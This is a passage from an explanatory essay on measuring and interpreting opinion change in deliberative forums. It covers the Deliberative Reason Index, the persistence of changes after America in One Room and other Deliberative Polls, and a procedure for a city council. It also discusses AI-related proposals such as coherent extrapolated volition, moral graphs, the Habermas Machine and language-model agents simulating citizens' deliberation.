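| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The control groups make it unlikely that answering twice explains the gains, although they had only 20 and 19 members. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that information can also raise the score and that its effect is hard to isolate. Private thought may account for much of the largest gain in the table, since the Bloomfield Track jurors changed their minds considerably before the formal discussion.

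Of the forums' features, group building, the work a group does at the start to prepare for deliberating together, had the strongest link to a high score. Niemeyer and colleagues graded it from 1, where participants barely met before the information began, to 5, where they worked out their own rules for discussion and trained in mindfulness. Each additional point was associated with a score about 0.08 higher. Group building seemed to help most with complex issues, which otherwise tended to lower the score. Longer events did not score higher. On complex issues, scores were lower when participants had the prospect of directly influencing policy, perhaps because they began to argue strategically.

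*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (Veri and Niemeyer, 2025) added three Swiss forums, for a total of 22 cases and 427 participants. The index rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect, but the results varied widely. It rose significantly in 14 cases, fell significantly in one, and didn't change significantly in the other seven. These tests probably understate the uncertainty because each person's score depends on everyone else's answers, so the members of a twelve-person jury don't provide twelve independent results.

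Veri and Niemeyer also looked for combinations of features that went with large gains.

- Ordinary citizens improved on simple issues when their forum had a strong influence on the decision, as in a case about a bridge in Fremantle.
- Ordinary citizens also improved in long events with thorough group building, no vote and little influence on policy.
- Stakeholders with a strong influence on the decision made little or no progress.
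- Short events that ended in a vote, with little group building or influence on policy, also did poorly.

The results for combinations of features are suggestive at best, because six features that can each be present or absent make 64 possible combinations, far more than 22 forums can cover. None of the forums combined group building with voting, so what looks like a benefit of group building could partly be a benefit of not having to vote. An organiser would still lose little by letting participants write their own rules on the first morning.

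### Does the index penalise conformity?

A sceptic can object that a group might become coherent by adopting one person's view. If an eloquent engineer persuades everyone to judge the street only by traffic flow, they may all endorse the same considerations and rank the options in the same order. Both correlations would then be 1 for every pair, and so would the index, even if the engineer had left out most of what mattered to the group.

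Niemeyer and colleagues reply that conformity should lower the index. They argue that people who give in to a group will agree more about the options without agreeing more about the considerations, which widens the gap between the two correlations. They concede that conformity on both options and considerations would raise the index.

The reply works only for pairs who agree about the options at least as much as they agree about the considerations. Suppose two people begin with agreement of c = 0.6 on considerations and p = 0.1 on preferences, so their score is 0. If one of them moves toward the other's ranking purely to fit in, until p is 0.6, their score rises to 1. Further conformity would lower it. Niemeyer and colleagues report that many of their forums began with more agreement on considerations than on preferences. In such forums, some conformity on the options alone would raise the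 index.

Pairs who disagreed throughout provide better evidence. In the plots for the Uppsala forums, pairs who still differed on both considerations and options also moved toward perfect consistency. These people can't have simply copied each other, but they could have copied others. If a group splits into two camps and everyone adopts their own camp's reasons and rankings as a package, pairs within a camp agree on everything, and pairs across the camps disagree to the same degree on reasons and rankings. The index would then be close to 1 even if nobody had weighed any reasons.

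Niemeyer and colleagues also point out that participants answer privately, so they gain nothing socially by conforming. But privacy did not remove the group's influence in the Lyon experiment. Niemeyer and colleagues found no sign that framing by experts drove the gains. They think it unlikely when the speakers disagree, and see nothing wrong with participants accepting an expert's framework after reflection. A council could reasonably agree if it knew the participants had reflected, but that is what it hoped to learn from the index.

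Even without social pressure, a group can become more coherent because dissenters leave. In one Australian forum on climate change, the more committed sceptics left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the index then improved. The results also depend on the list of statements. If no statement mentions permits for drivers with disabled passengers, a group can score perfectly without having heard of such permits. Researchers traditionally draw the statements from interviews and media coverage, and Flechtner notes that the lack of a standard method makes scores hard to compare.

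Flechtner recommends measuring the diversity of participants' views alongside the index, because people who already think alike can look coherent without having resolved any differences. By his measure, groups of language models start with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies.

The council could also compare the resident with people from other tables. If her table had settled on its own idea of which reasons support which option, her scores with her tablemates would be high and her scores with people from other tables would be lower. If both were equally high, her table would be less likely to have made up the link between reasons and options. This check would not detect a framing that every table took from the same briefing.

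### What a group's coherence says about one member

When the index rises among participants but not in the control group, the event has probably made participants' choices more consistent with the reasons they endorse. This helps a council even if the choices are no more accurate, because the council can see which considerations divide people and design a compromise around them, or at least explain to the losing side what the disagreement was about.

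The resident may be the exception. Suppose she agrees with her table on nearly all thirty statements, but the one about frail relatives who need a car at the door outweighs all the others for her. She therefore opposes full closure, while most of her table supports it. The index gives every statement the same weight. With c at 0.9 and p at −0.4, her typical pair would score −1.6, which counts as poor reasoning on this index. Yet her ranking follows from what she cares about most. If she gave up her father's visits to agree with the others, the group's index would rise, but her answer would be further from her considered preference.

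This may also explain part of the difference between citizens and stakeholders. Veri and Niemeyer suspect that stakeholders reason strategically when the decision affects them. Some may do so, but others, like the resident who lives on the street, may have one strong reason that can't be weighed properly using a general list of statements.

For one person, a better comparison is with her answers to questions the council could ask before the event about how much quiet, children's safety and her father's visits matter to her. On Sunday, it could check whether her 7 or her 4 fits those answers better, given what she has since learned about the plan. If the 4 fits better, she has probably corrected her rating by her own standards. If it fits only the values she reports on Sunday, the weekend has changed her values too, and the council can't judge from the coherence of her new answers whether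 she was right to change them.

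## Whether the changes last

Persistence is the share of a change that remains when people answer again weeks or months later. Suppose the council surveys the resident again the following summer and she rates the plan 6. She has moved back two of the three points by which she had changed her rating, so the persistence of her change is one-third.

Many people would take the 6 as a sign that the 4 was never her considered preference. A preference she has thought through rests on reasons that still hold when she gets home, such as her father's trouble with walking, while one she absorbed from the mood of the room has no reasons to sustain it. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, note that less elaborated opinions may be less stable, and they recommend follow-up surveys to find out whether people changed their minds by thinking.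 If this argument is right, revised preferences should outlast the event.

### America in One Room

The best-documented test is America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019 with 523 deliberators, all registered voters, and 844 controls. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of these as extremely partisan. On each of the 26, at least 15 per cent of Democrats and at least 15 per cent of Republicans gave the most extreme rating, at opposite ends of the scale. Most people in each party who took a side also took the same side as their party's extremes.

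By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some shifts reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the toughest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores, and its last column shows the change that remained after ten months as a fraction of the original change.

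| Issue area | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The three largest shifts had mostly disappeared by July 2020, and views on the environment had moved back past their starting point. Health care is the exception, but its change was only about a quarter of a point, and the pandemic could have affected views on health care by the time of the July survey. The averages also don't show how individuals changed. The figure for immigration would be the same whether every participant kept 28 per cent of her change or 28 per cent of them kept all of it and the rest returned to their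 original views.

Even the remaining third may not be due to the weekend. When Fishkin and colleagues compared the participants with the controls, the long-term effects on policy views appeared to "wash out". Either the controls' views had changed about as much over the ten months, or the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, describes the remaining differences as significant compared with the control group, but the article it summarises doesn't support this.

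### Votes and engagement a year later

The two groups did differ in how they meant to vote. In October 2020, Biden led Trump by 28 points among the participants (59.5 to 31.3 per cent) and by 4 points among the controls (44.6 to 40.8 per cent).

Much of this gap probably existed before anyone went to Dallas. The participants' average policy score in the first survey was already 0.33 points more liberal than the controls', which is more than the 0.27 points they moved over the weekend. They were also better educated. To account for these differences, Fishkin and colleagues built a model of how people would vote from the controls' backgrounds and 2019 opinions, including their views of the two candidates. The model's predictions were close for most participants, but those who had started slightly left of the middle, with scores between 3 and 5, chose Biden more often than it predicted. The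 researchers estimate that the weekend's policy shifts raised the chance of a vote for Biden by about 2 percentage points for the whole sample and 5 for this group.

Participants also followed the campaign more closely than controls and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress, although this difference appeared only in the months after the event. Fishkin and colleagues call the combination a civic awakening. It suggests the weekend had a lasting effect on how people approached politics, even though most of their ratings reverted. People who follow a campaign closely also see more of its messages, which could have helped to undo the changes of opinion.

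The votes also allow a rough check on the ratings. In models covering both participants and controls, the policy scores from July 2020 predicted people's reported votes best, followed by the scores from before the weekend and then, slightly behind those, the scores from the end of it. If votes show what people want, the revised preferences were the least accurate of the three. But the July scores were the most recent, which gave them an advantage, and people vote for parties and personalities as well as policies.

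### Other follow-ups

In other cases, more of the change seems to have lasted. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab surveyed just over 500 deliberators and a control group again about three months after an online *America in One Room* event on democratic reform. The percentages below are for Republicans on three proposals.

| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of change remaining |
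|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports online voter registration | 30 | 48 | 38 | 44% |
| Supports restoring felons' voting rights on release | 35 | 57 | 48 | 59% |
| Opposes letting party representatives challenge voters and counts | 31 | 63 | 59 | 88% |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the changes it reports are significant compared with the controls' changes over the same period, but it does not give the controls' figures. It also reports only proposals on which the change lasted, whereas the Dallas scores cover all 26 partisan proposals. That choice alone would make persistence look higher. The 88 per cent needs particular care because opposition to partisan challenges among all participants fell from 72 to 59 per cent over the three months. If Republicans' opposition fell only four points, everyone else's must have fallen far more.

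The evidence on first-time voters is more limited. CDDRL (2024) reports that 430 of them deliberated in July 2024. Siu, in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, describes two later surveys, one before that year's election and one after, and reports "some persistent opinion changes", including more commitment to bipartisan solutions on energy. Her summary gives no figures and mentions no control group, so it can't show whether other young voters' opinions changed in the same way during the campaign.

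In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues looked at how climate change affected votes a year after a 2021 event on climate policy, which had 962 deliberators and 661 controls. Deliberators who considered climate more important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while the link was very weak among controls. This shows a lasting difference in how people connected the issue with their vote, but it doesn't show whether deliberators kept their revised views on particular policies.

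The follow-up in the Hungarian district of Kaposvár came after the longest interval and most resembles the one in Dallas. Lengyel and colleagues interviewed 90 participants about fourteen months after a weekend event in June 2008, along with 96 people who had shown interest but not attended. The share of participants who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38 to 17 per cent over the weekend, then rose to 43. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53 to 80 per cent, then fell to 59. Among those who had not attended, views on both questions were much the same at the start and the end, so the weekend probably caused the temporary changes. Participants' support for a larger government role, even if it meant higher taxes, kept rising after the event, from 28 per cent before it to 34 at its end and 42 at the follow-up.

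### Why people go back

Reversion has at least three explanations, and they differ on whether the resident's 4 or her 6 is closer to her considered preference.

The first possibility is that the setting produced the resident's 4. In Dallas, people spent the whole weekend with the same group of about 13 and got to know one another personally. By the following July, their warmer feelings toward the other party had faded along with their new policy views, as one would expect if the views had depended on those feelings. In the Lyon experiment, rich participants lost most of their generosity minutes after leaving the people they had chatted with. If the resident's 4 also depended on the setting, her 6 is the better answer.

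A second possibility is that the 4 was sound but she has forgotten why she gave it. She remembers the quiet evenings she was promised, but no longer thinks about the route the traffic would take. The evidence for forgetting is mixed. Involve reports that participants in the Danish poll on the euro still had their new knowledge three months later, including of arguments they disagreed with. In Kaposvár, participants still knew more about topics such as the rules on welfare benefits after a year, although their opinions on jobs and benefits had reverted. However, someone can remember the rules and still forget the argument that made them seem important.

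The third explanation is that one-sided messages displaced what the resident had learned. The Dallas participants went home to a bitter presidential campaign. In the event on democratic reform, the share of Republicans who thought that more opportunities to register would mean more fraud fell from 57 to 41 per cent, but was 49 per cent three months later. About half of that change lasted, close to the share that lasted for online registration. The preference and a reason for it therefore faded at about the same rate. This would happen if party messages revived the fear of fraud, but also if people forgot the case against it. New messages can also inform people. If the resident learned in the spring that the plan included permits for disabled passengers, her 6 would be better informed than her 4.

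### Telling the explanations apart

A single survey ten months later can't separate an effect of the setting from forgetting or displacement, but surveys in between would help. An effect of the setting should fade within days of going home, while forgetting should be more gradual. Displacement should depend on what people see and hear, so among the Dallas participants it should have been stronger in those from states where the candidates campaigned hardest.

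The council could also ask the resident for the strongest reasons she heard on each side. If she now writes 6 but can still explain why she wrote 4, forgetting is not the cause. For a firmer test, the council could send a random half of the participants a page of the weekend's arguments shortly before the follow-up. If only their ratings returned to Sunday's level, the lost changes had probably depended on reasons people no longer had in mind.

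A second deliberation, with different people, different experts and a briefing by a different author, would test how much the setting influenced the resident. If she went from 6 back to 4, the people at her first table would be a poor explanation for her first 4. But something common to both weekends, such as the expectation that participants should be fair to everyone, could still have pushed her the same way twice.

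Finally, the council could show her the 4 and the 6 and ask which she stands by. It should first show her the reasons she gave for each, since she may otherwise just defend her current view. She may also misremember how far she moved. In *Awareness of opinion change*, Himmelroos and Christensen studied whether participants in two deliberative events could tell how much their opinions had changed. They note that researchers have done surprisingly little work on this question.

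### Whether reversion matters

Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion does not undermine public consultation. A Deliberative Poll is meant to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with competing arguments. Because memories fade afterwards and people return to their usual friends and news sources, the researchers expect some reversion. They accept that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes such events will make society as a whole more deliberative.

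The reply works if people forgot their reasons. A student who proves a theorem in June and can't reproduce the proof in December was still right in June. After ten months, the resident may no longer remember the information she needs to form a considered preference. In that case her later answer is no more authoritative than her earlier one, and a change doesn't have to last to be accurate. But the reply assumes that the weekend improved her judgement. If the setting produced the 4, asking her while the issues were fresh only recorded the distortion at its strongest.

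A lasting preference isn't necessarily accurate either. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin and colleagues, cites research showing that misinformation continues to influence people after they have seen it corrected. If a confident speaker at the resident's table had given a false figure for the traffic, her 4 might have lasted for years. Many initial preferences also last for years, including that of the neighbour who has stopped hoping for a quiet bedroom.

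Whether a change lasts is still evidence of whether it was sound, though often weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all changes at an event are sound and half come from the setting. After a year, 50 per cent of the sound changes survive, but only 20 per cent of the others do. A change that lasts then has a 71 per cent chance of being sound (0.25 out of 0.35), and one that fades has a 38 per cent chance (0.25 out of 0.65). With these figures, the council should trust the resident's 4 somewhat less after seeing her 6, but should not discard it.

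## Using deliberation to find out what people value

The official writing the council's report has three ratings from the resident: the 7, the 4 and the 6 from the following summer. Much of her difficulty in choosing between them comes from decisions made before the weekend, such as what to ask, when to ask it and whom to compare the participants with.

### A procedure for the council

1. Decide what the answer is for. If the council wants to compensate households for lost parking, it needs to know what each household wants. If it wants advice on closing the street, it needs people's judgement about the city. It can ask both questions, but it should keep the answers apart.
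2. Take the first answers privately, before inviting anyone to an event, because people who expect to deliberate start preparing. Ask for the main reason behind each rating, and how much quiet, safety and access matter to the person.
3. Divide the people who agree to take part into three groups at random. Controls only answer the questionnaires. Readers also get the briefing and time to think about it. Deliberators get the briefing, the time and a discussion, at tables that the organisers fill at random.
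4. Ask again after the briefing, after the time for private reflection and after the discussion.
5. Take the final answers privately too, with reasons and the strongest argument the person heard against her view.
6. Show each participant her first and last answers, with the reasons she gave for each, and ask which she stands by. She should be able to choose neither.
7. Ask all three groups again some months later, since opinions often revert.
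8. Publish the first and last answers side by side, with the reasons, the briefing and the objections that participants heard.

Suppose the people who began at 7 end at an average of 6.4 if they were controls, 5 if they were readers and 4 if they were deliberators. Being asked again then accounts for 0.6 points of the deliberators' change, the briefing and private thought for 1.4, and the discussion for the remaining 1 point. An official who distrusts the discussion can therefore use the readers' 5, which reflects the information without the group's influence, rather than going back to the original 7.

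A South Korean panel shows why the fourth step matters. In 2017 it considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among panel members who took a side, 57.0 per cent favoured finishing them at first, 59.3 per cent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 per cent after a three-day session of discussion. If the organisers had run only the first and last surveys, they might have credited the discussion with a shift that happened before the session began.

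The figure could have stayed steady during the session because similar numbers of people changed sides in each direction. The committee that ran the poll released individual answers only from the first survey, so outsiders can't check. A council can avoid this problem by publishing a table like the one below, whose figures for 200 deliberators are invented.

| First answer | For on Sunday | Undecided on Sunday | Against on Sunday | Total |
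|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 70 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Against | 10 | 5 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 90 | 20 | 90 | 200 |

Support fell by only 10 people, but 75 of the 200 gave a different answer.

Telling the effect of discussion from that of reading takes more people than most events have. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the council wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between readers and deliberators, each group needs

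n = 2 × (2.8 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 250 people,

where 2.8 is the usual multiplier for that chance and a 5 per cent significance threshold. If each table of ten also shifts its members by about 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, the number rises to about 450. A council with 200 participants can still follow the procedure, but it should expect to detect only large effects of discussion.

People's written reasons sometimes conflict with their choices. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied such conflicts in a Dutch consultation in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies and 876 of them explained at least one choice. For example, someone might back a policy that others support for its sustainability, but write only about cost. The researchers' estimates of people's values matched the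 judgements of human evaluators better when they gave the written reasons priority over conflicting choices.

The evaluators were not the participants, so this doesn't prove that the reasons revealed what people valued. In Wilson and Schooler's jam experiment, the reasons that were easiest to put into words led people away from their first reactions. Liscio and colleagues also propose going back to people whose reasons and choices conflict and asking them about it, which is safer.

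### When the first answer should count for more

The council should rely on initial answers to predict how the city would vote next week or how many drivers would ignore a barrier, because most people will act on the views they have now.

The first answer can also be better evidence of what a participant wants. The resident has slept beside the traffic for years, and nobody at her table knows better how much it bothers her. If she learned nothing new about the plan's effect on her household, something else must explain a lower household rating on Sunday. Long experience is a less reliable guide to what someone wants when, like her neighbour, they have stopped hoping for quiet.

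The official should also give the initial answers more weight if she finds that the briefing left out something important, such as the permit for disabled passengers, or that tables with similar opinions at the start ended far apart. If the tables ended far apart but the briefing was sound, the readers' answers are again a better replacement than the initial ones.

The resident's response to seeing both answers also matters. People tend to defend their latest view, so if she picks her earlier answer, the 7, and says she felt awkward disagreeing with a table of pleasant people, the official has good reason to believe her.

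### The people who stayed at home

Suppose the weekend goes well, and most of the 200 deliberators end up against the plan while the rest of the city still favours it. The participants started out with much the same mix of opinions as the city, but became less like everyone else as they learned more. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting such a group settle the matter. She argues that people who did not take part have not heard the arguments and can't tell whether they would have been convinced, so accepting the group's conclusion would be blind deference. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) similarly argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that nobody can attribute the result of a Deliberative Poll to a whole population that has not debated the question equally well.

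Fishkin replies that the result is hypothetical, showing what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. He therefore requires a sample that matches the public in its attitudes as well as its demographics.

A council can test this prediction by holding a second weekend with a new sample and a new briefing. Bias from people refusing to take part is harder to correct. Revel and Pénigaud put the usual acceptance rate for citizens' assemblies at 8 to 13 per cent. Organisers can adjust for age and education, but people willing to give up several weekends may also be unusually open to persuasion, and a second sample would have the same bias.

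Even a correct prediction would not answer Lafont's objection. A surgeon may be right that her patient would agree to an operation if he understood it, but she still has to explain it and ask him. Fishkin's reply gives the council a reason to learn from the revised preferences, but doesn't permit it to act as if the city had agreed.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a binding decision than against a survey of values. If the council publishes the deliberators' reasons and then lets the city vote, residents can judge the reasons for themselves. The council could first send the reasons to a random sample of people who did not deliberate. If their views moved in the same direction as the deliberators' views, that would support Fishkin's prediction. It would also meet part of Lafont's objection, because these people would have seen the arguments.

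### What humanity would want

An AI system that acts for very many people needs goals that they would accept, so its designers have to decide which of people's preferences to use. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the AI should act on idealized preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together". According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict these wishes, repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and find the desires that converge.

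The first two conditions roughly match a briefing and time for private reflection. The condition about growing up together differs by making other people's influence part of the standard. If the resident had grown up with the shopkeeper, the cyclists and the woman whose mother uses a wheelchair, she might understand their needs far better than she could after one weekend, but she might also have absorbed their prejudices. Acting only on desires that converge would not screen out those prejudices, because conformity also makes people's desires converge.

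Yudkowsky's formula adds that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want. People could then rule out conformity, but this is circular because an idealized self would be choosing the process that creates it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) raise a more practical objection in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, which is that it is unclear how an AI would do any of this. They also dislike treating people as black boxes whose wishes a machine infers by watching them.

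*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes collecting people's judgements through online discussion and voting, and using them to guide AI systems and institutions such as governments. Its target is the "will of humanity", which it represents as a table where each row contains one person's judgements of possible futures. It follows Thomas Hobbes in defining will as the last desire or aversion before someone acts.

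Under this definition, a later preference automatically replaces an earlier one, but only when it leads to action. The resident did nothing about the plan on Sunday, so if she votes on it the following summer, her will is whatever she wants then, even if she has forgotten what she learned. The definition suits a theory of why people act, but it gives no reason to think that her last preference is her most considered one.

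Konya and colleagues also leave open how to combine the rows into a decision, and acknowledge that some readers will find this unsatisfactory. Existing tools need some method for this. On Remesh, a platform from the company where Konya works, participants write opinions and vote on some of those written by others. According to Revel and Pénigaud, software then estimates the missing votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent, and looks for statements with support across different groups.

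Revel and Pénigaud give an example of how much the result depends on this last step. One statement has the support of 80 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans, and another has the support of 30 and 35 per cent respectively. A rule that rewards support from both parties selects the second statement as "common ground". If the parties are equally large, only 32.5 per cent of people support that statement, compared with 45 per cent for the first.

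They conclude that a collective will is indeterminate, so no procedure can simply find it. Reasonable voting rules pick different winners from the same preferences, and a secret ballot can give a different result from a public one without either being the true result. They distinguish the instinctive opinions an ordinary poll collects from the reflective ones a Deliberative Poll collects, but they deny that reflection removes the indeterminacy. A summary of public opinion should therefore guide further debate but never be treated as a binding instruction.

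Revel and Pénigaud's argument applies less directly to one person, because the resident's considered preference may be a range, but no voting rule is needed to find it. The argument also doesn't imply that all procedures are equally good, since they require a summary to respond to real changes in what people want. An official can reject a number based on a misleading briefing while accepting that no single number is the will of the city.

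### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues recorded people's values in a "moral graph", a map with arrows from less wise values to wiser ones. The method does not average values or count votes for each one. They think averaging would discard what people learn as they come to understand their own values better. They tested the method on 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and politics.

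1. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and the third from someone asking about the weapons used in the Capitol riot of January 6th.
2. GPT-4, a language model, interviewed the participant about how a chatbot should respond. When someone offered a slogan, it asked what she had paid attention to in real choices of her own.
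3. The model summarised the answers on a "values card", which lists what a person with that value attends to when choosing. Participants could edit the card.
4. The model wrote short stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three of these and said whether the person in the story had become wiser.
5. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation.
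6. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the votes for A also help D.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. This can happen because the wiser value makes clear what was important about the other or balances it with something else. Suppose the resident starts by valuing quiet at home and comes to value a quiet street that frail visitors can still reach. She no longer needs the old value, because the new one includes it.

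The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought their own value ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, the researchers looked at 60 conversations with women who had considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts in advance. This is limited evidence, since it concerns one value on one question, and that value appeared in only 22 per cent of the women's conversations.

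The definition of "wiser" is close to what accuracy should mean for a change of mind. The test is whether the new value keeps what mattered in the old one, which is a better test than which value is more popular. If the resident herself saw the change as an improvement, that would be good evidence that her new value was closer to what she would hold on reflection.

But the participants judged fictional people, in stories that GPT-4 was instructed to write so that each change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result and that nobody yet knows how much a convincing story can sway people. The near absence of cycles is also less impressive because one model wrote all the stories, and a consistent storyteller will tend to produce consistent arrows. The researchers could test for this influence by giving random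 halves of the participants equally persuasive stories that run in opposite directions. If each half approved the move it had read about, the arrows would reflect the storytelling.

The official also can't use the graph to decide whether to record a 7 or a 4, because it ranks values, and two people who share a value can rate the street differently if they disagree about where the traffic will go. The resident may also disagree with the majority about which values are wiser. The graph is a good source of questions to ask her, such as whether a value that others found wiser includes everything she cared about.

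### An AI as mediator

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with groups of about five people. As Revel and Pénigaud describe the process, each person privately writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model, which has learned from each person's earlier rankings on other issues, predicts how they would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions to select four drafts for the group to rank. Participants then criticise the winner in writing, and the process runs once more.

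Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators. Flechtner argues that this doesn't show they reasoned their way to common ground, because they would also rank a statement highly if it were vague enough for everyone to accept. Results from a related system, Generative Social Choice, give this doubt some support. Revel and Pénigaud report that its participants liked statements from a simple request to a language model about as much as those from its far more elaborate procedure. High ratings are therefore little evidence of how a statement was produced. Flechtner suggests measuring whether participants' reasons and preferences fit together better after deliberation.

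Writing to a machine removes some of the pressure of talking around a table. The resident doesn't have to disagree with anyone face to face, and the most fluent speaker can't interrupt her. But the group now sees its options in the model's wording. If none of the model's drafts mentions people who can't walk far, the group may settle on a statement that leaves out her father, although she can object in the written round. The risk grows when a chatbot also supplies facts and counter-arguments, as in the tool that Revel and Pénigaud propose for prompting reflection. They worry that people could come to rely on such a tool to form their opinions. In Li and colleagues' experiment, opinions changed more after people used a chatbot than after they watched an unrelated video, even though the chatbot had been instructed to stay neutral.

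An organiser can measure how much the mediator steers people in much the same way as she would measure the influence of tables. She could randomly assign groups to two mediators built on different models and compare the final private ratings. Any difference beyond chance would come from the mediators. Close agreement would be only partly reassuring, because models trained on similar text could steer people the same way. Some groups should therefore have a human mediator or none.

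Revel and Pénigaud would not let such a system make binding decisions, however good its summaries. Unlike a vote count, the way a language model weighs people's words is hidden from them. They also can't hold the model responsible for a bad decision the way they can an elected official.

### Simulated deliberators

Bringing several hundred people together for a weekend is expensive, and some researchers have proposed letting language models play the participants. Flechtner tested how well models deliberate in 1,980 runs with five AI agents each, using topics from twelve real citizens' assemblies. The agents' discussions scored about as well as those of human participants for respect, justification and similar qualities. But the agents improved less on the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares people's reasons with their choices. When they had detailed instructions on how to deliberate,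 their score rose by only about 0.03 relative to agents that just answered the survey twice, while the score in the human assemblies rose by about 0.10. On some ethical questions, such as Uppsala's policy on begging, the agents' scores fell.

The agents had a narrow range of views, so in a small follow-up of 60 runs, Flechtner gave each one a set of values drawn from real participants' answers. This made the agent groups more varied than human ones, but their index did not improve.

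Jang and colleagues compared six newer models with real people. They first gave one model 640 Korean personas with realistic ages, education and regions, and asked it eight questions from national surveys. Its answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups by 29 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group more favourable than another, the model got the direction of the difference right in 49 and wrong in 51.

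The agents then debated in groups of six for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent of them changed sides. Most of the groups reached nearly the same result when each agent saw only its own earlier words, so the changes may not have come from persuasion. Similarly, in the Meta forums, people who never deliberated changed their answers almost as much as those who did.

The hardest test was the Shin-Kori poll. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents, each with the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated. The table shows the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors.

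| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Lowest of the six models | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Highest of the six models | 89.0 | 63.3 | 49.1 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result. Every model correctly gave the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so a lack of information about the outcome doesn't explain the failure.

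The agents also responded to each other unusually. Jang and colleagues showed them an argument against their position and varied its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When it was presented as their own previous statement, between 81 and 93 per cent changed sides. An organiser who studied these agents to learn about group pressure would see something quite different from what happens at the resident's table.

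The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the simulated debate was much less substantial than three days with experts and moderators, so better simulations may predict results more accurately. A council has no good reason to use a simulation in place of residents until one has predicted the results of several real events in advance, and even then Lafont's objection would remain.

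Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments. Over three rounds, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, although the researchers could not check whether real people would raise the same ones. A council could run such a debate before printing its briefing, to look for points the briefing has missed. The debate might include a question about permits for disabled passengers, for example. The council would still need to ask the resident whether a permit would solve the problem of her father's visits.
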